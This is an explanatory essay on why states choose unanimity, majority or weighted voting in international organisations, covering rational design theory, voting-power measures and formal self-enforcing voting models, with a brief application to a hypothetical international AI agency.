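# Why States Choose Unanimity, Majority or Weighted Voting, and Which Rules They Would Accept for an International AI Agency

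## Voting rules and the cooperation problems behind them

States create international organisations by agreement to manage things they cannot manage well alone, such as trade, emergency lending or peace and security. Each organisation needs a rule for how its members make decisions, and states have chosen very different rules. In the United Nations (UN) General Assembly, Tuvalu's vote counts as much as China's. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, the United States alone holds about a sixth of the votes. In the World Trade Organization (WTO), an objection from any one of the 166 members can stop a decision.

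Rational design theory is an attempt to explain such differences. In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal argued that states deliberately shape their institutions to solve the particular problem they face. They call the question of who decides *control*. Control also depends on how an organisation raises its money and picks its officials, but they concentrate on voting rules, which outsiders can observe. They allow that states sometimes misread their situation or make mistakes, so they claim that states design institutions for a purpose, not that the designs always succeed. If they are right, the theory should also help predict the voting rule of an organisation that does not exist yet, such as an international agency for artificial intelligence (AI), from the problem its members would face.

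### Equal votes and the power to block

Koremenos and colleagues focus on whether a voting rule gives all members equal votes and whether it lets a minority veto decisions. Most rules in use differ on at least one of these features.

| Rule | Are votes equal? | What it takes to block | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Yes | One member voting against | Council of the EU, on foreign policy |
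| Consensus | Yes, though nobody votes | One member present and objecting | WTO |
| Simple majority | Yes | Half of those voting | UN General Assembly, ordinary questions |
| Qualified majority | Yes, in its plain form | More than a third, if the bar is two-thirds | UN General Assembly, important questions |
| Weighted voting | No | Depends on the weights and the threshold | IMF |
| Veto for a few | One vote each, but unequal powers | One permanent member, or any seven members | UN Security Council |

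Unanimity and consensus both let a single state block a decision. Under unanimity, a state does this by voting against. Ministers of the European Union's 27 member states decide this way on foreign policy, enlargement and the EU's finances, and an abstention does not block the decision, according to the Council of the EU's *How does the Council vote?*. Under consensus, there is no vote. A footnote to the WTO's founding treaty defines consensus to mean that a decision passes if no member present at the meeting formally objects. South Centre's *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (2026), a note from a research body of developing countries, concludes that new rules of procedure could add notice periods or a way to refer deadlocked matters elsewhere, but could not alter that definition.

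The treaty provides for a vote when consensus fails, as the law firm Steptoe points out in *Tensions between consensus and voting in WTO decision-making*, but consensus remains the preferred method and can be very hard to reach. In March 2026, an investment agreement that 129 members had already approved failed to enter the WTO's rulebook for lack of consensus, according to Bruegel's *EU policy on the World Trade Organization* (2026).

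Majority rule keeps votes equal but removes each state's veto. Under Article 18 of the United Nations Charter, each member of the General Assembly has one vote, and most questions need a majority of the members present and voting. "Important questions", including the budget, the admission of new members and recommendations on peace and security, need two-thirds. This higher threshold is called a qualified majority, and it allows a blocking minority, a group just large enough to stop a decision.

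The EU's own qualified majority is a hybrid that requires the support of 55% of the member states (15 of the 27) representing 65% of the EU's population, so large countries count for more. Under this rule, which took effect in 2014, a blocking minority must include at least four states with at least 35% of the population, so three large countries cannot block a decision by themselves (Europa.ba, 2014).

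In weighted voting, some members have more votes than others. In the IMF, votes are weighted by each country's financial contribution. The Security Council's fifteen members have one vote each, but their power is unequal because a decision of substance needs nine votes, including the "concurring votes" of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In June 2025, a resolution demanding a ceasefire in Gaza failed because the United States voted against it, although the other fourteen members voted in favour, according to UN Geneva's *US vetoes Security Council resolution demanding permanent ceasefire in Gaza* (2025). In April 2026, China and Russia vetoed a resolution on the Strait of Hormuz that had eleven votes in favour, according to UN News' *Security Council* (2026).

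Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, think the root problem is the intellectual difficulty of devising any rule that lets a group decide efficiently and also protects each member's legitimate interests. A veto protects its holder completely but prevents many decisions that nearly everyone else wants.

### Votes are not power

A state's number of votes can be a very misleading measure of its influence. Suppose that states A, B and C hold 50, 49 and 1 votes, and that a proposal needs 51 to pass. Only three coalitions can pass it: A with B (99 votes), A with C (51), and all three together (100). B and C together fall one vote short. A state's power can be measured by counting the winning coalitions that would fail if it left. All three would fail without A. Only the coalition of A and B would fail without B, because A and C can still pass the proposal if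 B leaves the full group. Similarly, only the coalition of A and C would fail without C. The counts are 3, 1 and 1, so B has no more power than C, even though B has 49 votes and C has 1.

Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, calls a member *critical* to a coalition when its departure turns a winning coalition into a losing one. The Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, divides the number of coalitions in which a member is critical by the sum of those numbers for all members. In this example, the results are 60%, 20% and 20%. Voting power also depends on the threshold. If the threshold rises by one vote, to 52, and each member's votes stay the same, A and C can no longer pass anything together. A and B are then critical in two coalitions each and C in none, so A and B have equal power and C has none.

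Until 1973, Luxembourg was in a position close to C's. It had one vote in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, but that vote could never change the outcome (Leech 2002, *Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund*).

The IMF shows the same effect on a larger scale. Petróczy calculates that the United States, with 16.49% of the votes, has 23.26% of the voting power when a decision needs half the votes. Some major decisions require 85%, and the United States can block any of these alone because the other 190 members together hold only 83.51%. Yet its share of voting power at that threshold falls to 2.91%, the same as Japan's, China's and Germany's, because a coalition with 85% of the votes rarely has many to spare, and losing a medium-sized member can also defeat the proposal. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation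 in the wartime talks that created the IMF, had warned the Americans that a high threshold would also let groups of smaller countries block what Washington wanted. Leech therefore distinguishes the power to prevent action from the power to initiate it.

High thresholds also make decisions rarer. Three states can form eight coalitions, counting the empty one. Three of these win at a threshold of 51, two at 52, and only one under unanimity. In the IMF, roughly half of all coalitions would win at a threshold of 50%, but Petróczy finds that barely a quarter would win at 58%.

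These figures describe the rules but poorly predict how governments will vote, because the index treats every coalition as equally likely, while real governments have allies and rivals. Petróczy reports that Aleskerov and colleagues (2008) allowed for regional and political ties and found that, at thresholds such as 85%, the group of countries around the Netherlands had more power on the IMF's Executive Board than the United States.

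Another doubt is whether formal votes matter at all in bodies that hardly ever hold one. IMF directors, for example, avoid contested votes and look for consensus. Leech argues that votes still matter because the directors bargain knowing who would win one. This seems right, but it is a claim about how bargaining works that his calculations do not test.

### What makes agreement difficult

Whether a state should want a veto depends on what it is trying to agree on with other states. Rational design theory sorts cooperation problems into a few types, and its conjectures about control link some of them to particular voting rules.

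A *distribution problem* arises when several agreements would benefit everyone but the parties disagree about which to choose. For example, two states that want to trade equipment may need a common technical standard. If both adopt standard X, the first gains 3 and the second gains 2. If both adopt standard Y, the first gains 2 and the second gains 3. If they choose differently, neither gains anything. Game theorists call this the Battle of the Sexes. Once both states use the same standard, neither would profit by switching alone, so nobody has to police the agreement. If the gains were 10 and 1 instead of 3 and 2, each state would have far more reason to hold out for the standard it prefers. If both preferred the same standard, there would be no distribution problem. Koremenos and colleagues give the example of salmon off the west coast of North America, where Canada and the United States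 know how many fish there are to catch and have to settle each country's share.

An *enforcement problem* arises when states gain by breaking an agreement that they want others to keep. The usual illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two states might agree to limit a weapon. If both comply, each gains 3 a year. If only one cheats, it gains 5 and the other gets nothing. If both cheat, each gains 1. In a single year, each state does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and gain 1 instead of 3.

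Repetition can rescue the agreement. Suppose each state complies until the other cheats, and never complies again after that. A state that cheats now gets 5 once and 1 a year from then on. Let *d*, the discount factor, be the value that a state puts on a gain next year as a fraction of the same gain this year. Complying pays as long as

3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*),

which works out at *d* ≥ 1/2. If the gain from cheating rises from 5 to 9, *d* has to be at least 3/4. Koremenos and colleagues measure the severity of an enforcement problem by this minimum. It is a property of the issue, set by the gains at stake and by how often the states deal with each other, and it is separate from how patient any government happens to be.

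Most real issues involve both problems. To protect the ozone layer, governments had to divide up the cuts in harmful chemicals, which cost some countries much more than others, and then make sure everyone carried them out.

Another cooperation problem is uncertainty, which comes in three kinds. Koremenos and colleagues find all three in the dispute over European restrictions on American beef from cattle that had received hormones. There was *uncertainty about the state of the world*, meaning that states did not know what consequences their actions would have, because they did not know whether the hormones harmed people. There was *uncertainty about preferences*, because European governments might have wanted to protect either consumers' health or farmers' profits. There was also *uncertainty about behaviour*. Labels on imported beef might have let shoppers decide for themselves, but no one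 could be sure that sellers would label it honestly. Bans on chemical and biological weapons face the same difficulty.

Uncertainty is easy to confuse with a distribution problem. When Japan and the United States work together on a missile defence system, they know they will share the findings but not whether the system will work. In the salmon case, the states know what there is to share but not how they will share it. The distinction matters because Koremenos and colleagues think that uncertainty about the state of the world can make cooperation easier under some conditions, while uncertainty about behaviour often makes it harder.

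Finally, some states matter more to the problem than others, regardless of how many votes the organisation gives them. This is called *power asymmetry*. Many countries produce oil, for example, but a few dominate world production, and an agreement without them would achieve little.

### Leaving, and doing nothing

A large state's weight inside an organisation depends partly on its *outside option*, which is what it can get by staying out or leaving. In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that it was leaving OPEC, the oil producers' organisation, after more than fifty years. It had long disputed its production quota, according to The National (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper. Axios' *UAE leaves OPEC to pursue "accelerated" production* (2026) reports that the country had been pumping about 3 million barrels a day before the war with Iran, against a capacity of around 4.8 million. OPEC's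 members decide everything of substance by unanimity, so the UAE could block decisions but could not force through a larger quota for itself. The unused capacity made leaving attractive, and because the UAE was the group's third-largest producer, its departure weakened OPEC's hold on prices.

States can also move an issue to a different organisation without leaving the old one. Koremenos and colleagues note that the countries that generate most of the world's patents took intellectual property to the WTO because it had better means of enforcement than the UN agency that already specialised in the subject.

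The value of a veto also depends on the *default outcome*, which is what happens if the body takes no decision. For 28 years WTO members charged no customs duties on electronic transmissions, under a temporary ban they had to keep renewing. They failed to renew it at their conference in Yaoundé in March 2026, and it lapsed. According to USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), which gives the American negotiators' side, 164 members had agreed on an extension to the end of 2030, and Brazil and Turkey blocked it. Bloomberg Government's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026) attributes the stalemate to disagreement over the length of the extension, which makes it a distribution problem as well.

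Because the ban was temporary, an opponent could end it just by objecting to its renewal. If members had made it permanent, as the United States proposed in November 2025, the same consensus rule would have required Brazil and Turkey to get every other member's agreement to end it. The deadlock hurt the United States less than it might have because dozens of countries had already promised not to tax its digital transmissions.

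The founders of an international AI agency would have to choose from these same rules, knowing that some states could walk away and that the agency might often fail to decide. The open questions are which rule they would accept and what evidence could show this, since no such agency has voted yet.

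## What rational design theory predicts about voting rules

Control is one of five design features that Koremenos and colleagues set out to explain. *Membership* concerns who may join: the G7 admits a few rich countries, while the UN is open to almost all. *Scope* is the range of issues an institution covers. *Centralisation* is the extent to which a single body performs shared tasks, such as collecting information or judging disputes. *Flexibility* is an institution's ability to adapt to new circumstances, for example by letting a member suspend an obligation in an emergency. Koremenos and colleagues explain differences in these features by distribution and enforcement problems, the three kinds of uncertainty, the number of states involved and the inequalities among them.

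The theory rests on four assumptions. First, states design institutions deliberately to advance their joint interests, although the result is a compromise that may not be what any one of them wanted. Second, they value future gains enough for cooperation to be possible. Third, setting up and running an institution takes resources, and negotiations slow down as more states take part. Fourth, states are *risk-averse*. Given a choice between a certain gain of 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10, a risk-averse state takes the 5, although the gamble is worth the same on average.

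From this starting point, Koremenos and colleagues develop sixteen conjectures, each linking one condition to one design feature. The conjectures are comparative. For example, they predict that each member of a fifty-member body will have less control than each member of a ten-member body, if nothing else differs, but not that the larger body will use majority rule. Koremenos and colleagues call these claims conjectures because nobody derived them formally from a single model. Each closely resembles results in existing mathematical work, but those models make different assumptions, so the conjectures may not be consistent with one another. In *Rational Design*, their conclusion to the same project, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) add that the field was far from being able to build a general formal model of international institutions.

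### More members, less control for each

Three of the sixteen conjectures concern control. Conjecture V1 holds that each state's control decreases as the number of members increases. A state without a veto will sometimes lose a vote that matters to it, but it accepts this because the other members can no longer veto decisions it wants.

A simplified calculation shows why the number of states matters. Suppose each proposal has a 90% chance of bringing any given state a gain of 1 and a 10% chance of bringing it a loss of 1. The chances are independent across states, and each state votes for whatever benefits it. Under unanimity, a proposal passes only if it benefits everyone, which happens 73% of the time with three states but only 6% of the time with 27. The average gain per proposal is therefore 0.73 for each state in the small group and 0.06 for each state in the large one. Under majority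 rule, nearly everything passes and the average gain is about 0.8 in both groups. Three states therefore give up very little by keeping their vetoes, while 27 would lose almost all the benefit of cooperating.

To support V1, Koremenos and colleagues cite Brian Barry's finding that majority voting gives members the highest expected benefit when issues recur and affect everyone symmetrically. They also cite James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's argument that unanimity would produce efficient outcomes if bargaining took no time or effort, but that the case for smaller majorities grows stronger as decisions become harder to reach. Koremenos and colleagues' main example is the EU, which moved towards qualified majority voting as it admitted more members.

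The argument depends heavily on this symmetry. A state that expects to be in the minority again and again has no reason to accept majority rule just because the organisation is large. They also acknowledge in a footnote that founders may choose the membership and the voting rule together. If states that want vetoes keep their organisation small for that reason, the voting rule explains the number of members, not the other way round.

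### Larger contributions, more control

V2 holds that control becomes more unequal as contributions become more unequal. A contribution can be money or behaviour that the institution needs to succeed. Larger contributors demand more say, and the other states grant it to make sure those contributors take part. On this account, the permanent members of the Security Council have vetoes because the UN needed their armies and money to enforce its resolutions, and the largest economies have the most votes in the IMF because they supply its capital.

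The reasoning resembles the *Shapley value*, which divides the proceeds of cooperation according to what each participant brings. Suppose an agreement is worth 12 if state A and at least one of states B and C join it, and nothing otherwise. The three states can join one at a time in six possible orders. In each order, the state whose arrival makes the agreement work is credited with the 12, and each state's share is its average credit across the six orders. A gets the credit in four orders, B in one and C in one, so A's share is 8 and the others get 2 each. If the agreement instead needs all three states, the last to join gets the credit. Each state is last in two of the six orders, so each gets 4, however much bigger A is. By this logic, a state earns more control by being hard to do without, which is not quite the same as being large.

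V2 also doesn't specify what form the inequality should take. It fits the IMF, which gives its main contributors more votes, and the Security Council, which gives a few states a veto, equally well. Contributions are also not always fixed before states negotiate control. At the Bretton Woods conference, which created the IMF, the American government limited the largest contribution to what Congress would authorise, so that weighted voting would give no other country more control than the United States. Koremenos and colleagues count this as an illustration of V2, though they admit that the logic is slightly different. The logic is arguably closer to the reverse of V2, since the desire for control shaped the contributions.

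The conjecture should be most accurate for new institutions. Voting rules are hard to change, so in older institutions rising powers tend to have too little weight and declining powers too much. Germany and Japan still have no permanent seats on the Security Council because of a decision made in 1944–45.

### More uncertainty, more power to block

According to V3, individual control, meaning the power to block undesirable outcomes, increases with uncertainty about the state of the world. Each state can have a veto, or a high voting threshold can let groups of states block a decision together. Koremenos and colleagues compare this to the United States Congress, where legislators often fund a project in every member's district because any of them might otherwise be left out of the majority that divides the money.

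In the calculation above, a harmful proposal hurt a state only as much as a good one helped it. If the harm rises to 5, unanimity becomes the better rule in the group of three, yielding an average of 0.73 per proposal against 0.49 under majority rule. In the group of 27, majority rule is still better, yielding 0.4 against 0.06 under unanimity. The 27 states would do better with vetoes only if the harm exceeded about 8.4.

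Uncertainty adds to this when states are risk-averse. If the 27 states know that the harm will be 8, majority rule is slightly better for them. If the harm is equally likely to be 2 or 14, the average is still 8, and a risk-neutral state would still choose majority rule. A risk-averse state gives more weight to the possibility of 14 and may insist on a veto. V3 therefore follows from uncertainty only if states are assumed to be risk-averse.

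Another condition, which Koremenos and colleagues do not spell out, is that a veto protects a state only if it can recognise a harmful proposal before the vote. A veto is very valuable to a state that does not know when it signs the treaty which decisions would harm it, but will know when each one comes up. If the harm becomes visible only years after the decision, the state will probably have voted in favour, and it will need a way to reverse the decision or to leave. Under unanimity, reversing the decision may itself require everyone's consent.

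They originally proposed a fourth conjecture about control, that the power to block increases with the severity of the distribution problem. They dropped it because they decided it was logically equivalent to V3, although the project's case studies strongly supported it. They reasoned that states want a veto because they do not know who will gain and who will lose. When states know this in advance, they can deal with it in other ways.

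This is not fully convincing. A state that knows it will be outvoted on fishing quotas every year has an obvious reason to want a veto, even without uncertainty. Other members could offer it a guaranteed quota or some payment instead, but the two conjectures are equivalent only if such alternatives to a veto are always available. It seems better to keep the conjectures separate when predicting how a particular state will bargain. A government that fears unknown losses might accept a veto that expires once the facts are clearer, while one that expects a known loss would want to keep its veto as long as the loss continues.

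### When the conjectures conflict

An organisation might have 150 members, two of which supply most of the resources, and deal with a technology whose effects are hard to foresee. Its size is a reason to deny vetoes to individual states, the unequal contributions are a reason to give the two main contributors more power than the rest, and the uncertainty is a reason for all 150 to want some power to block decisions. Majority rule with equal votes would suit the size of the membership but might drive away the two main contributors. Giving only those two a veto would keep them in but leave the other 148 without protection against decisions that could harm them. Unanimity would protect everyone but might prevent the organisation from deciding anything.

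The conjectures give the direction of each pressure but not its size, so they cannot be used to predict which pressure will prevail. In the example of the 27 states, the answer changed when the harm passed 8.4, but nobody has comparable numbers for a real organisation. Koremenos and colleagues recognise that their design principles can conflict. In their example, an enforcement problem favours a smaller membership while a distribution problem favours a larger one, and they conclude that states then need a more complex design.

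Some complex voting rules can be understood as compromises among the three conjectures. Weighted votes with a high threshold, as in the IMF, give large contributors more influence and still let groups of smaller states block a decision. States can also use different rules in different bodies. The European Payments Union did this after the Second World War, with majority voting on its managing board and a veto for each European government in a parent organisation. But almost any mixed rule can be presented as a compromise afterwards, so the conjectures are more useful for identifying rules that states should not be expected to adopt. If a very large organisation with very unequal contributions and great uncertainty adopted simple majority rule with equal votes for its most important decisions, that would be evidence against two of the three conjectures.

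### Substitutes for a veto

Even that result would not be decisive, because states can protect themselves without a veto. An *escape clause* lets a state suspend an obligation in particular circumstances, such as a sudden surge in steel imports. In effect, the state vetoes the rule for itself while other states remain bound by it. Escape clauses have to place a burden on the governments that use them, or governments will invoke them whenever an obligation is inconvenient. A withdrawal clause lets a state leave the agreement altogether.

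States can also agree for a limited time. Commodity agreements typically expire after five to seven years, so a member that does badly can refuse to renew on the same terms. Under the Antarctic Treaty, the parties could change the treaty only by unanimous consent for the first thirty years. After that, when they knew much more about how the treaty worked, a state could press for renegotiation under majority rule. This illustrates V3 well, because the veto gave way as uncertainty declined, though Koremenos and colleagues use it to illustrate flexibility.

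Another method is *issue linkage*, which means negotiating two subjects together. If one state cares more about issue X and another cares more about issue Y, each can give way on the issue that matters less to it. For example, non-nuclear states that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave up nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Similarly, a state that expects to lose some votes may accept majority rule if it gains enough on other issues. But each added issue makes bargaining harder and gives someone another chance to hold up the whole agreement, and failure on one subject can cause the others to fail.

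States can also reduce uncertainty by pooling research. Koremenos and colleagues separately conjecture that uncertainty about the state of the world leads to more centralisation. They point out that states may respond to this uncertainty by sharing information, increasing blocking power, or both.

Some of these substitutes work better than others. An escape clause frees a state from its own obligations but does not restrain other states. If an organisation permits a dangerous activity, a member that voted against the decision gains little from the right not to take part. Withdrawal has the same weakness, and only a state with a good alternative to membership can threaten it credibly. Renegotiation becomes harder as membership grows. Commodity agreements among forty or so countries, for example, come up for renegotiation much less often than monetary agreements within the G7. A veto is therefore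 hardest to replace when a decision affects everyone, including states that opted out, and when the membership is too large to renegotiate regularly.

That last inference goes beyond the theory. Koremenos and colleagues state that they offer no argument about when states will choose one solution over another, which weakens any prediction about voting rules alone. If uncertainty is high and an organisation still votes by majority, V3 may be wrong, or an escape clause may be protecting states as a veto would. To tell the difference, a researcher has to look at the whole treaty, including its exit terms, its duration and the powers it gives to each body. Those powers matter because states may readily accept majority rule in a body that can only make recommendations.

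### Deep uncertainty, norms and power

In *Driving with the Rearview Mirror* (2001), published in the same special issue as the framework, the political scientist Alexander Wendt called the project impressive on its own terms but argued that it neglected rival explanations of how states design institutions.

One of his objections is that the theory treats uncertainty as *risk*, where states know the possible outcomes and can attach probabilities to them, as in the calculation with harms of 2 and 14. Under deeper uncertainty, states cannot attach the probabilities, or cannot even list the outcomes. Koremenos and colleagues accept the criticism but defend their choice on practical grounds, since existing theory had more to offer about risk. They add that states do not build extensive institutions without some understanding of the problem. In the climate negotiations, for example, governments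 spent the first years reaching a common understanding of it. *Uncertainty, Risk, Power and the Limits of International Relations Theory* later made the same criticism of scholarship on security and political economy in general.

The concession matters especially for V3. Deep uncertainty might make governments hold more tightly to a veto, or it might equally lead them to copy the rules of a familiar organisation because they cannot calculate which rule would serve them best. V3 gives no reason to expect one response over the other. The observation that states first work out what they are dealing with is also less reassuring for a technology that changes faster than negotiators can agree about it.

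Wendt also argued that in some areas states follow a *logic of appropriateness*, doing what they consider right for a state like themselves instead of calculating the consequences. He suggested that states will prefer rigid rules on such issues; human rights law, for example, has no exemption for mass murder. Koremenos and colleagues answered with a random sample of 149 international agreements, in which 24% of the human rights agreements had escape clauses, compared with 5.4% of the economic ones.

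This is a good answer about flexibility, but it does not deal with voting, where norms may matter more. V2 predicts that China would have more votes than Tuvalu in the UN General Assembly. In fact each has one vote, which the principle that sovereign states are equals explains more directly. A defender of the theory could reply that the Assembly mostly makes recommendations, so large states lose little by accepting equal votes there. Both explanations are plausible, and the project was not designed to choose between them. Its organisers chose not to test their conjectures against rival theories, partly because they expected critics to accuse them of rigging the comparison if the rivals lost.

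Wendt's title refers to a different worry, that designing new institutions requires knowing what works and what is worth wanting, not just explaining past ones. Koremenos and colleagues largely agree. This worry matters less for forecasting which rule states would accept, since governments can accept a bad rule.

Duffield (2003), in *The Limits of “Rational Design”*, criticised the project from within its own rationalist approach. He argued that it left out the most obvious causes of institutional design, including power and existing institutions. The organisers had already argued that V2 deals partly with power, and that omitting power would not distort their other results because it was probably unrelated to the conditions they studied. Duffield disagreed, because power affects how much a state fears another's gains and how badly it suffers when another cheats. He seems right, since the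 same unequal agreement is a more serious distribution problem for a state that expects its rival to use the extra gains against it.

His point about existing institutions matters just as much for voting. Creating an organisation is expensive, and risk-averse states may prefer to give a new task to an existing organisation. If they do, that organisation's voting rule will probably apply to the new task, even though its founders chose the rule for a different problem.

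The most damaging criticism concerns measurement. Critics have long complained that rational choice theorists can adjust their theories to fit any case. Duffield argues more specifically that international politics always involves some uncertainty, so uncertainty explains nothing unless researchers can distinguish high levels from low. The framework included no method for doing this, and most of the case studies noted only whether a problem was present. The studies also defined design features inconsistently. A study of NATO judged membership by how strict the entry criteria were, while a study of trade counted the states that joined.

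Koremenos and colleagues had already answered the general charge. They wrote the conjectures before the case studies began, and some of the conjectures failed. All three studies that examined the conjecture that enforcement problems lead to restricted membership contradicted it. Where a contributor revised a conjecture to fit a case, Koremenos and colleagues treat the revision as a new idea that still needs testing. Koremenos and Snidal (2003) replied to Duffield in *Moving Forward, One Step at a Time* that they had deliberately limited the project to explicit and observable arrangements, and that a common theory made the separate case studies more informative together.

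These replies show that evidence could contradict the theory, which its harshest critics do not concede. They do not solve the problem for V3, because a researcher who already knows that an organisation has vetoes can still decide that its founders faced great uncertainty, even if the conjecture was written in advance. V1 is much less vulnerable, since anyone can count members, and V2 is fairly safe where contributions are in money. The evidence on control was also sparse, with only four tests across the eight case studies, and Koremenos and colleagues do not claim much for it. A fair test of V3 would need someone to rate the uncertainty founders faced in many more organisations, without knowing the voting rules.

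## Formal models of voting without an enforcer

Economists had been modelling the choice of voting rules since the early 1960s, long before Koremenos and colleagues proposed their conjectures. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked which rule a person would choose for a group before knowing what the group would vote on. They answered it in the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* by comparing two costs.

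*External costs* are the losses a member expects from decisions that others make against its interests. They fall as more members have to agree, and reach zero under unanimity. *Decision-making costs* are the time and effort needed to reach agreement. They rise as more members have to agree, and climb steeply near unanimity, because each member can hold out for most of the gains when a proposal needs everyone's consent. When it needs only some of the members, others can take the place of anyone who asks for too much. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two costs.

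For example, suppose that ten states need *k* votes to pass a decision, that each state's expected harm from being outvoted is (10 − *k*)², and that its burden from reaching agreement is *k*²/2. The best threshold is seven, where the total is 33.5, compared with 34 at six, 36 at eight and 50 under unanimity. If the expected harm doubles, the best threshold rises to eight. Buchanan and Tullock therefore expect a group to use different rules for different subjects. They expect something close to unanimity where a decision could severely harm a member, for a reason similar to the one behind V3.

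*The Rule of Unanimity* argues that if reaching agreement took no effort, unanimity would not block worthwhile decisions, because members who gained from a proposal could always compensate those who lost. For instance, residents around a smoky factory could pay its owners to install cleaner equipment. *The Costs of Decision-Making* points out that if only the effort of deciding mattered, dictatorship would be the best rule. *On the Optimal Majority Rule*, a later model of large committees, has a similar trade-off, in which unanimity causes too much delay and a low threshold lets poor proposals through.

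In 1969 the political scientist Douglas Rae proposed that simple majority is the best rule. Taylor (1969) proved this in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*. Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, give a much shorter argument for a version in which every member cares equally about getting its way. Majority rule always sides with the larger group, which satisfies more members than siding with the smaller one, so no other rule can satisfy more members on average.

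If the members are also equally likely to favour change, each of them does best under majority rule, even if that likelihood is only 1%. This is because, on the rare occasions when most members favour change, any given member is more likely to be among them than among the opponents. When members' preferences are correlated, however, another rule can sometimes be better for everyone, as Schmitz and Tröger (2010) show in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*.

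Neither approach explains why unanimity is so common among states. Rae's argument favours simple majority in an organisation of any size, and the difficulty of reaching agreement should make a veto for every member very unattractive in a body as large as the WTO. Buchanan and Tullock could reply that states want vetoes because they fear severe harm. But both approaches also assume that members who lose a vote will obey the result. Courts and police can enforce obedience within a country, but most international organisations have nobody to compel a state.

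### Complying after losing a vote

Maggi and Morelli (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, built a model of voting without an enforcer. *N* states repeatedly decide whether to act together, and an action works only if all of them take part. In a customs union, for example, one member that refuses to raise the common tariff can undo the effect of the increase for everyone.

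If all the states act, each receives a benefit *B*. Acting costs a state either a low amount, θL, or a high amount, θH, with *B* between the two. States with low costs therefore favour the action and states with high costs oppose it. Each state knows only its own cost, so the states vote to find out how many are in favour. They choose the voting rule before any of them knows which side it will be on in future votes.

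If *n* states have low costs, the total benefit of acting is *NB* and the total cost is *n*θL + (*N* − *n*)θH. The benefit is at least as large as the cost when

*n* ≥ *N*(θH − *B*)/(θH − θL).

The ideal quota is the smallest whole number that satisfies this. With an enforcer, the states would adopt it. Without one, and with only one decision to make, an outvoted state would refuse to act because acting would leave it worse off. The best the states can then do is require unanimity, acting only when everyone votes in favour. Any lower threshold would require a reason for outvoted states to comply, as well as the coordination that unanimity needs.

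Repetition can supply this reason, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, if any refusal to carry out a decision ends all cooperation for good. An outvoted state saves θH − *B* by refusing, but gives up *U*, its average gain per period under the voting rule, in every later period. With the discount factor *d*, it complies if

θH − *B* ≤ *dU*/(1 − *d*).

A voting rule that meets this condition is *self-enforcing*. The 2003 working paper illustrates the ideal quota with two states, a benefit of 1, and costs of 0.5 or 1.2. The formula gives 2 × 0.2/0.7, or about 0.57, so the quota is one vote. The states should act even if only one is in favour, because the supporter gains 0.5 and the opponent loses only 0.2.

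To find out whether the opponent would comply, assume each state's cost is equally likely to be low or high, independently of the other's. The table shows the first state's gain in each case. The second state's average gain is the same.

| First state | Second state | Probability | Gain if both must agree | Gain if one supporter is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | In favour | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
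| In favour | Opposed | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Opposed | In favour | 1/4 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Opposed | Opposed | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | | **0.125** | **0.2** |

Acting when either state is in favour yields 0.2 per period, against 0.125 under unanimity. An outvoted state saves 0.2 by refusing, so it complies if 0.2 ≤ 0.2*d*/(1 − *d*), which means that *d* must be at least 0.5. If *d* is 0.4, future cooperation is worth only 0.13 to the state, so it refuses. The two states then have to use unanimity, although both would be better off if they could bind themselves to the other rule.

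Maggi and Morelli's general results assume that the ideal quota is more than half the members but fewer than all, so they do not cover a two-state example in which one supporter is enough. Three states that each have a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5 or 1.5 fit the assumption, because their ideal quota is two. If the costs are again independent and equally likely, majority rule yields 0.125 per period and unanimity yields 0.0625. An outvoted state now saves 0.5 by refusing, so majority rule is self-enforcing only if *d* is at least 0.8.

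In the model, a larger organisation does not make compliance easier by raising its threshold from, say, 60% to 80%. An outvoted state still saves just as much by refusing to comply, and the organisation is worth less to it because some worthwhile decisions no longer pass. Only unanimity removes the temptation to refuse, because no state is ever outvoted. The need for compliance can therefore explain why states choose unanimity over the ideal quota, but not why they would choose a threshold in between. The model can explain a two-thirds rule only if the costs and benefits make two-thirds the ideal quota.

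The discount factor reflects a government's patience, but it is also lower if the government may not survive until the next decision, and higher if decisions come up more often. A government that values a gain next year at 60% of the same gain today has a *d* of 0.6 in a body that decides once a year, but about 0.88 in one that decides every quarter. If each decision is worth the same in both bodies, the three states could sustain majority rule in the quarterly body but not in the annual one. Maggi and Morelli therefore expect majority rule in busier organisations and among more stable governments.

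### When majority rule can last

Maggi and Morelli also predict that states with similar interests are more likely to use majority rule. This is surprising because such states would rarely block one another under unanimity. Suppose the three states have the same cost in half of all periods and independent costs in the other half. Majority rule is then worth about 0.19 per period and unanimity about 0.16, so the advantage of majority rule is only half as large as before. But the organisation is worth more, which gives an outvoted state more to lose, so majority rule becomes self-enforcing at a discount factor of about 0.73 instead of 0.8.

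This prediction depends heavily on the threat to end all cooperation, which Maggi and Morelli acknowledge is hard to believe because every state would want to resume cooperating after a breach. If the states went back to unanimity instead, a state that refused to comply would lose only the difference between the two rules. The more similar the states' interests, the smaller that difference, so the discount factor needed for majority rule would rise, from about 0.89 to 0.94 in the example, and the prediction would be reversed. Maggi and Morelli suggest expelling the offender, which would hurt it as much as a complete breakdown but hurt the others much less. That threat is credible against a state the others can do without, but weak against one whose participation they need.

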